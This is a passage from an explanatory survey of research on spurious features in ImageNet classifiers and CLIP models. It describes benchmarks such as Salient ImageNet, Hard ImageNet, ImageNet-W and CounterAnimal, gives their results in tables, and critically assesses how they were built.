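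For example, a ResNet-50 has a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, which gives a gap of 26.9 points and an average of 71.0%. The largest possible gap with that average is 57.9 points (100% core and 42.1% spurious), so the model's RCS is 26.9/57.9, or 0.46.

Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks, including these:

| Network | Type | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
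|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Convolutional | 84.7% | 85.1% | 45.0% | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Convolutional | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | Convolutional | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 |
| ViT-T/16 | Transformer | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
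| DINO ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 91.2% | 85.3% | 70.0% | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 |
| DeiT-B/16 | Transformer | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers depend more on spurious features, and CLIP transformers most of all. Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

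The ranking of network types is doubtful because RCS does not fully separate noise tolerance from reliance on context. DeiT-B/16 loses only about four points when noise covers the object, so the test is weak evidence of which region the network uses. Of the 42 networks, ViT-T/16 has the lowest accuracy without noise and the lowest core accuracy, yet it has the fourth-highest RCS.

Noise can also help. EfficientNet-B4 scored four points higher with noise around the object than without it, perhaps because the noise hid distracting objects.

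### Training with core risk minimization

Singla and colleagues also used the masks for training. Core risk minimization (CoRM) asks a network to classify each image correctly even with noise outside its core region:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z\odot(1-c)),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $c$ is the core mask, $f_\theta$ the network and $\ell$ its error against the label $y$. If the mask covers the whole image, no noise remains and CoRM becomes ERM.

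Averaging over all possible noise is impractical, so they tried two approximations. One adds a single random noise pattern to some training batches and leaves the others clean, because constant noise reduced accuracy on clean images. The other, saliency regularization, penalizes the network if small changes outside the core region would alter its error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \left\lVert (1-c)\odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right\rVert^2$$

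All the results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on Salient ImageNet-1M, averaged over four runs.

| Training | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Saliency regularization | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Using both methods raised core accuracy by 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Spurious accuracy fell, so the network did not simply become more tolerant of noise everywhere. But training with noise outside the object closely resembles the test. The background is still recognizable at $\sigma$ = 0.25, and a network could learn to use it despite the noise. Saliency regularization, which adds no noise, gained only 2.4 points by itself, little more than the variation between runs. Natural photographs in which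 the context changes would provide better evidence, but this experiment did not include any.

ERM's core accuracy here is also 32 points lower than the pretrained ResNet-50's in the previous table. The pretrained network had probably been trained on the test images, and its training recipe was different. So these numbers are comparable only within one experiment.

Singla and colleagues trained on fixed central crops because they had computed the masks after cropping. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of object size and position in ImageNet, notes that remedies for spurious features are less well tested when the object's size or location changes.

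### Testing without noise

Members of the same group later criticized the noise test in *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022). They object that noisy images are unnatural and that the results depend on the strength of the noise. They also consider the test unfair for comparing networks, because some networks, especially transformers, are trained with noisy images.

Their alternative keeps the workers' verdicts but leaves the photographs unaltered. For each class, they rank the images by how strongly they activate its spurious neurons $S$:

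$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{r_j(x)-\mu_j}{s_j},$$

where $r_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. High-ranking otters are in water and low-ranking ones are on land. The "spurious gap" is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

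Across the 357 classes with a spurious neuron, all 89 networks did worse on the low-ranked images, by roughly 10 to 30 points. Adversarially trained networks again did badly, but CLIP's result was the opposite of its result in the noise test. Without further training on ImageNet, CLIP did better on the low-ranked images than its accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict. This test is more convincing than the noise test because it uses real photographs from the validation set. CLIP's advantage may come from its larger and different training data rather than its design.

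In 15.7% of the classes, networks were less accurate when a spurious cue was present. For the car wheel class, for example, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked images, many of which show a car that belongs to another ImageNet class.

Wang and colleagues also used the ranking to choose training images. Retraining only the last layer on the 100 lowest-ranked images per class reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on misclassified images, the idea behind JTT, reduced the gap less and lowered accuracy more. Wang and colleagues suspect many of those images are mislabeled.

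Kang and colleagues also avoid noise, by removing patches of the image instead. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 divides a picture into 196 patches and can still process it if one is missing. They remove each patch in turn, then divide the largest effect outside the object's bounding box by the largest effect inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies on something other than the object. Among correctly classified images, space bars were in the top three classes for all three networks tested, which fits the workers' judgment that all five space bar neurons were spurious.

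Kang and colleagues also compared this test with a noise test based on Singla and Feizi's masks, using 4,375 images from 20 classes. The two tests agreed on whether an image showed spurious reliance in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the network and the version of the measure. The lower figure is weak support for either test, since two unrelated tests that each flagged 30% of images would agree 58% of the time. Kang and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the quality of the masks and artefacts from the noise. They also have not checked their measure against known spurious correlations.

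### Cues the masks can miss

All the cues in Salient ImageNet come from one robust network, so the dataset omits any cue that this network ignores. Wang and colleagues reply that networks trained on the same data learn much the same cues. On average, the spurious gaps of two networks had a correlation of 0.69 across classes. This supports using the known cues to test other networks, but it can't reveal missing cues, because the comparison covers only those that the robust network found.

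The method finds some cues that researchers already knew about. When Wang and colleagues fitted a new last layer to the robust network for Waterbirds, they found neurons that responded entirely to the background. But the method covers only five neurons per class. In the first release, spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so a longer list would probably contain more. *SpurLens* avoids relying on one image network by having GPT-4 suggest 32 possible cues for each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, a related dataset, though it can miss cues that GPT-4 doesn't suggest.

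The heat maps are also coarse. For an image of standard size, a ResNet-50's last feature map has only 7 by 7 cells, each scaled up to 32 pixels across. A mask for the water can easily include the edge of the duck, so adding noise to the masked area would degrade both.

Even with a perfect outline, workers would still have to decide what counts as part of the object. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognizable. Under the final wording, workers judged whether the feature was part of the object, so limbs counted as core. Some votes were still close. For one Alpine ibex neuron, three workers thought the highlighted region was the mountain or background and two thought it was the animal, so the feature was labeled spurious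 by one vote.

A spurious cue can also be useful evidence. Singla and colleagues describe a matchstick that the robust network recognized by its flame, although most of the matchstick was outside the picture. They also compared images wrongly and correctly assigned to each class. In 101 classes, the activations of core and spurious neurons differed in opposite directions between the two groups. The spurious neurons seemed to cause the mistakes in 84 of these classes, but helped to identify the object in the other 17.

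## What do ImageNet classifiers do when the object is hidden or absent?

If a network labels a photograph of an empty bird feeder "hummingbird", the feeder alone is enough to produce that label. This does not prove that the feeder matters when a bird is also in view. Testing that requires keeping the object and changing what surrounds it. Hard ImageNet erases the object, and Spurious ImageNet consists of photographs that never contained it. ImageNet-9, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet and ImageNet-W keep the object but change its background, size or position, or print text across the picture. All five can test a network already trained on ImageNet.

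### Erasing the object

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) covers the 15 classes for which Salient ImageNet had only spurious neurons. The classes include skis, snorkels, seat belts, hockey pucks and space bars. The dataset has 19,097 training and 750 validation images, and workers outlined the objects by hand.

The outlines allow the object to be removed in three ways. Graying out its pixels leaves its silhouette. Graying out the whole box around it hides the shape, but also some of the surroundings. The third method fills the box with a neighbouring piece of background. The table shows how often two pretrained networks still chose the original class after Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layer on the 15 classes. The lower rows add core risk minimization (CoRM) and DFR.

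| Network | Object visible | Gray object | Gray box | Background tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| DeiT-S, CoRM and DFR | 96.5% | 82.4% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50, CoRM and DFR | 91.3% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 63.9% |

Random guessing would give 6.7%. However, the networks had to pick one of the 15 classes, and "ski" is a sensible choice for a snowy slope if "no object" is not an option. A DeiT-S choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes is a better test, and it still predicted the missing object more than half the time under all three kinds of removal. That is several times as often as for 20 more typical ImageNet classes.

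Moayeri and colleagues also compared noise on the object with noise on the background. Background noise did more harm in most settings, which suggests that the networks rely on the surroundings even when the object is visible. The result depends partly on the method used to equalize the noise. With one of the two methods, at low strength, the retrained networks did about as well on Hard ImageNet as on the typical classes.

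The objects' size and position probably explain much of this reliance. They are smaller and farther from the centre than most ImageNet objects, and the usual centre crop of test images sometimes removes them completely. If cropping also removes them during training, the network has to learn "hockey puck" from pictures that show only ice and players.

CoRM and DFR together lowered accuracy on the erased images by about two to six points. They changed only the last layer, so the experiment does not show what training the whole network with the masks could do.

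### Photographs of the cue alone

Erasing an object produces pictures unlike any the network was trained on. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Spurious Features Everywhere* by looking for real photographs that show the cue without the object. They call a spurious feature "harmful" if it alone can make the network predict the class.

They first had to find such cues. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Multiplying them neuron by neuron gives $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$, whose entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ in which the training images of the class vary most. The contribution of each direction to the score is

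$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = s_l \sum_j v_{l,j}\,\big(\psi_{k,j}(x) - \bar\psi_{k,j}\big), \qquad s_l = \sum_j v_{l,j},$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons and $\bar\psi_k$ is the class average of $\psi_k$. For hummingbirds, one direction responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training images.

For each direction, the researchers started from a plain gray image and altered it to increase $\alpha$. If the resulting image showed a feeder but no bird, and the network classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder was probably a harmful cue. One person inspected ten directions per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the cues found. They agreed on 322 cues in 233 classes. The researchers also used the method to find the feeder cue in the robust network behind Salient ImageNet, where none of the five most important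 neurons had corresponded to it.

Spurious ImageNet covers 100 of these cues, with 75 photographs for each from OpenImages, a collection of nine million pictures. The photographs show, for example, graffiti without a freight car, eucalyptus without a koala and a storefront without a bookshop. Two people confirmed that each photograph showed the cue but not the object.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random test image of a real hummingbird than to a random picture of the cue. A network that ignores the cue should score close to 1. But the AUC doesn't count wrong predictions, so a network that gave every hummingbird 99% and every empty feeder 90% would also score 1, even though it misclassified every feeder.

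The table gives averages over the 100 classes. SpuFix, the paper's remedy, subtracts the positive contributions of the known spurious directions from the class score, without retraining:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\},$$

where $f_k$ is the original score and $S_k$ the set of spurious directions.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
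|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| EVA-G/14 | Other large collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

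Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, helps a lot. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so the network learns to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Pretraining on even more data brought no further gain, and flagpoles and bookshops remained a problem even with ImageNet-21k.

The scores are hard to generalize because of how Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks predicted the absent class. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four, and it also ranked the pictures that people chose from. Its score of 0.630 is therefore partly a result of the selection and does not measure how often an ordinary picture of a feeder would cause an error. The ViT-B was not one of the four, so its score of 0.850 is better evidence that different networks learn the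 same cues from ImageNet.

*SpurLens* tests newer multimodal models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, on the same 100 classes. It uses a different measure, so its results can't be added to this table.

### Swapping the background

A cue can also override an object that is present. All four networks that Neuhaus and colleagues used answered "hummingbird" for some photographs of bees on feeders, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. ImageNet-9, also known as the Backgrounds Challenge, measures this kind of effect systematically. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) merged many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, an automatic outlining tool, and pasted them onto other backgrounds, so ImageNet-9, like Waterbirds, consists largely of composite images.

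Three of its versions matter most. "Original" is the unedited photograph. "Mixed-Same" puts the object on a background from another image of its own class, such as an insect on another insect's leaf. "Mixed-Rand" takes the background from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the last two:

$$\text{BG-gap} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

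| Network | Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 small | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-50 | The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

Mixed-Same controls for the effect of pasting. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 loses 20 points of accuracy between Original and Mixed-Rand, but it loses 14 points between Original and Mixed-Same, where the background still suggests the right class. Rough edges and leftover traces of the old scene probably account for much of that 14-point loss. The misleading background accounts for the other 6 points, and without the control its effect would look more than three times as large.

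The same ResNet-50 depends much more on backgrounds when trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer categories or larger size explained the difference. Training on finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it, so the cause remains unknown.

For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background makes a network name the background's class. This figure comes from a search for the worst background for each object, so it is weak evidence about typical scenes. However, some backgrounds mislead a network on many objects. One taken from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

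Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these classified 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of that success may come from the size of the erased box, which is a clue to the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on backgrounds with the object removed, apparently by using the size of the hole.

Training on Mixed-Rand raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points, at the cost of lower accuracy on the original photographs.

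### Small objects in corners

ImageNet-9 does not show how large an object must be for a network to ignore a misleading background. *Corner Cases* introduced Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to test this. The researchers cut out the box around each object and filled the hole by inpainting, in which a model generates plausible background. They then pasted the box back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on the object's own background or one from another class. These combinations give 12 groups, each with 50 test images per class. The smallest box takes up a sixteenth of the 224-pixel-wide image and the largest a quarter.

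| Network | Object width | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 56 pixels | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 112 pixels | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
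| Hiera-B | 56 pixels | 49.5% | 34.3% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Hiera-B | 112 pixels | 74.1% | 69.3% | 47.3% | 37.8% |

On ordinary ImageNet images, these networks score 85.9%, 80.2% and 84.5%. Changing the background behind a centred object lowers ConvNeXt-B's score by 12 points when the object is largest and by 39 when it is smallest. Hiera, a newer transformer than DeiT, scores higher than ResNet-50 on ordinary images but lower whenever the background comes from another class.

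A second version pairs ten animal classes, mostly dogs, with backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-B could still recognize after the object was removed. Two of these background classes, snorkel and volleyball, are also in Hard ImageNet, which selected its classes by a different method. Even at the largest object size, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy falls to 45.4% with the object in the centre and 17.0% with it in the corner.

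These drops probably overstate the effect of context because the dataset has no equivalent of Mixed-Same. Changing the background also makes the edit more visible, since a rectangle cut from one scene stands out more in a different one. Inpainting adds a problem that Xiao and colleagues deliberately avoided, because a model that fills a hole in a picture of a flower may put an insect there. Some backgrounds also still contain an object that nobody boxed, so a classifier that correctly names that object is marked wrong.

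The small objects can still be recognized, however. When the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all 12 groups, its accuracy on the smallest objects in corners with other backgrounds rose from 6.8% to 54.5%. Part of this gain may come from learning to look for a pasted rectangle, but the network still had to recognize the object to name it.

With few examples from the harder groups, the usual remedies did not help much. Accuracy on the four hardest groups was 57.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 59.8% with DFR and 46.5% with JTT. A training recipe that blends, splices and partly erases images raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. But the same recipe lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 36.4% when the largest objects were placed in corners against other backgrounds. Blending and splicing also lowered accuracy on the hardest Spawrious test.

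### A watermark that signals "carton"

A spurious feature can also be something printed on the photograph. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures do. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes earlier research that found that a VGG16, an older convolutional network, used the characters to recognize cartons. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested for this cue with ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set in which every picture has the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times across the middle as a semi-transparent watermark.

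Adding a watermark to the images lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The carton result is more specific evidence that the model relies on the watermark, because a watermark can also lower accuracy just by covering the object. However, the result comes from only 50 carton pictures, so the 40-point rise means 20 more were classified correctly.

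The two effects separate when the text changes. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives these results for a ResNet-50:

| Watermark | Overall loss | Gain on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 points | 40 points |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 points | 34 points |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | 7.8 points | 4 points |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 points | 8 points |
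| Chinese, the numbers one to six | 6.1 points | 22 points |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | 2.7 points | 18 points |

The Arabic text does almost three times as much overall damage as the Japanese text but hardly biases the network towards "carton". Li and colleagues chose the text with the largest effect, so the drop to 49.4% is close to a worst case rather than typical of watermarks.

### Later networks and partial repairs

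Li and colleagues also tested larger networks on ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-W. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and SWAG is pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. All the networks below except ResNet-50 are ViT-L transformers.

| Network | ImageNet-9 gap | Loss on ImageNet-W | Gain on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained | 5.2 points | 25.4 points | 30 points |
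| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 6.5 points | 6.1 points | 34 points |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 3.5 points | 4.4 points | 22 points |
| CLIP, no ImageNet training | 3.7 points | 4.5 points | 12 points |
| SWAG, last layer only | 7.3 points | 5.7 points | 6 points |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | 2.9 points | 3.2 points | 20 points |

The transformers lose much less accuracy overall on ImageNet-W, but they still use the watermark as a cue for cartons. Fine-tuning all of SWAG on ImageNet, instead of only its last layer, more than halves the background gap but raises the gain on cartons from 6 points to 20. The carton gain probably rises because full fine-tuning exposes the whole network to ImageNet's watermarked cartons.

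Newer results are not directly comparable. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 with an adapted ImageNet-W to test how well one can remove a concept, such as the watermark, from a network's internal features.

Li and colleagues argue that reducing reliance on one cue often increases reliance on another, as in the game of Whac-A-Mole. Their ImageNet evidence is weak. Training a ResNet-50's last layer on swapped backgrounds narrowed the ImageNet-9 gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points and raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. The effect is much clearer on UrbanCars, where they introduced two cues, the background and a second object. GroupDRO with labels for the background alone cut the accuracy loss on unusual backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but increased the loss on unusual second objects from 11.3 to 26.9.

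Their remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited image and combines the answers. With a ResNet-50, it reduced the loss on ImageNet-W to 6.2 points, the gain on cartons to 10 and the background gap to 3.8. Because it trains on watermarks and swapped backgrounds much like those in the tests, the result shows that one network can handle several known cues but doesn't show that it would resist an unknown one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) argues that real data contain several spurious cues and that any set of edits covers only some of them.

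## Do vision-language models still depend on background and surrounding objects?

The classifiers in the previous section learned their misleading cues from ImageNet. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pictures and text, mostly from the web, where objects may appear with different cues. The models tested so far do depend on context, but CounterAnimal, a test built for CLIP, makes them seem more dependent than they are.

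### Classifying without training on the task

CLIP consists of one network for pictures and another for text. Training teaches them to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and takes the class whose sentence is closest to the picture:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big),$$

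where $f(x)$ is the vector for picture $x$ and $g(t_k)$ is the vector for the sentence about class $k$. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training examples for the task.

A zero-shot model never trains on Waterbirds, so the backgrounds there can mislead it only if it has already learned from the web that water suggests waterbirds. There is some sign of this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, where Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report that the worst-group accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when they cut out the bird and put it on gray. However, they used the correct label to choose the cut-out, and accuracy was only 86.8% when they chose it without the label.

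A benchmark for these models therefore has to find correlations the models have already learned. Counting the correlations directly is impractical when the training data contain billions of pictures, so the two main benchmarks described here, CounterAnimal and SpuriVerse, start from a model's errors.

### How CounterAnimal chose its backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings. They searched for animals that are also ImageNet classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed photographs with the wrong animal, damaged pixels, several classes in view or an animal that was mostly hidden or too small. They labeled the backgrounds of the remaining photographs by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, sky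 and road.

Next, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, the version of LAION with 400 million pictures, classified every photograph, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The result has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. These are examples for the CLIP model that made the selection:

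| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.4% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

The groups are based only on CLIP's accuracy, so Wang and colleagues checked separately whether the easy backgrounds are also more common. They searched LAION-5B, a larger collection, for each animal and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. Some counts are tiny (one flamingo in water and none in the sky), but the pattern supports the idea that CLIP does better on backgrounds it has seen more often.

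### The accuracy drops

Every CLIP model in the main comparison did worse on the hard group. In the table, "OpenAI" means the private data used to train the original CLIP. DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are large collections of web images filtered for quality.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (made the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
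| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, larger images | DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 points |
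| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

Larger networks and better-filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone did little. Training a ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, a fivefold increase in data, reduced the drop only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Two early chat models that build on CLIP's image network, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, had drops of 8 and 10 points when choosing among 20 easily confused classes. Their accuracy was below 50% even on the easy group.

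Learning from captions doesn't remove the problem, since matching a picture to the words "polar bear" rewards a network for recognizing snow if the two usually appear together. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified CLIP with linear networks and two classes, $y = \pm 1$. Each picture has a core feature centered on $y$ and a background feature centered on $\mu a$. In training, $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$, which is close to 1. If the background feature is strong enough ($\mu \ge 1 + \sigma_c^2/2$), the error on pictures whose background contradicts the class is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, with

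$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$ are the spreads of the core and background features, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $p$ approaches 1, the numerator becomes zero or negative, so the error is at least 50%, no better than guessing. For example, with $\sigma_c = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$ and $\mu = 2$, $\kappa$ is −0.4 and the error is at least 66%. Real networks are not linear, so the theorem shows that the CLIP objective can fail in this way but does not establish how often it does.

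### Does the selection favor ImageNet models?

At the same network size, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 drops by 15.5 points and the two CLIP versions by 23.5 and 30.2. The backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model, which biases the comparison against CLIP and may explain why the result seems to contradict the usual finding that CLIP is more robust.

Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The backgrounds changed for many animals. For ostriches, for example, the hard background was water when CLIP chose and rock when the ResNet-50 did. The table compares the drops, in points:

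| Model | Backgrounds chosen by CLIP ViT-B/32 | Backgrounds chosen by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The order of the ViT-B/32 models reverses. The cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's CLIP and the ImageNet model, because neither was used for the selection. Averaged over the two versions, CLIP drops by 21.7 points and the ImageNet model by 19.2, so most of the difference between them disappears. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has learned cues of its own, but not that ImageNet models depend less on backgrounds in general. Wang and colleagues deliberately built the test around CLIP's errors, and they fairly point out that researchers had built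 older tests around the errors of ImageNet models.

CLIP does comparatively well on tests that use ImageNet's cues. *From What to How* (2025) tested cues including 50 from Spurious ImageNet, and CLIP resisted them better than linear classifiers did. Each kind of model seems to do worst on cues from its own training data.

The selection also depended on the exact wording of the text. When Wang and colleagues replaced the single sentence per class with an average over 80 phrasings, the drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the CLIP model that made the selection, but only from 23.5 to 20.1 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

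### How much of the drop comes from the background?

A photograph may be hard to recognize for reasons other than its background. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, so its shape differs too. Rubinstein and colleagues separated the two effects by cutting out the animals and placing them on gray. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the gap remained without the background, so the hard animals must be harder to recognize in themselves or harder to cut out cleanly.

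Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to the background. They group similar patches of an image, block CLIP's attention to one group at a time, and measure how much the image's match with the predicted class weakens. They count an error as background-driven if the important patches lie mainly outside the animal. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. That is about 2.0 and 3.4 errors per 100 photographs, so background-driven errors explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the easy and hard photographs. Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

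This method probably understates the effect. A network can rely mainly on a jaguar's spots and still predict "cheetah" because of the grass, and the method would count this error as a confusion between similar animals. The cut-out test measures the background's effect more directly and suggests that the background causes somewhat less than half of the ViT-L/14's drop.

Agarwal and colleagues also had an image-editing model place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, and tested 18 versions of CLIP and similar models. Shrinking the object reduced accuracy the most. SigLIP 2 (ViT-B/16, with 512-pixel images) fell from 64.9% to 36.4% accuracy, while the share of its errors driven by the background rose from 20% to 39%. Context matters more when the object takes up little of the picture, as it did for the ImageNet classifiers tested on small pasted objects.

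### Finding cues through wrong answers

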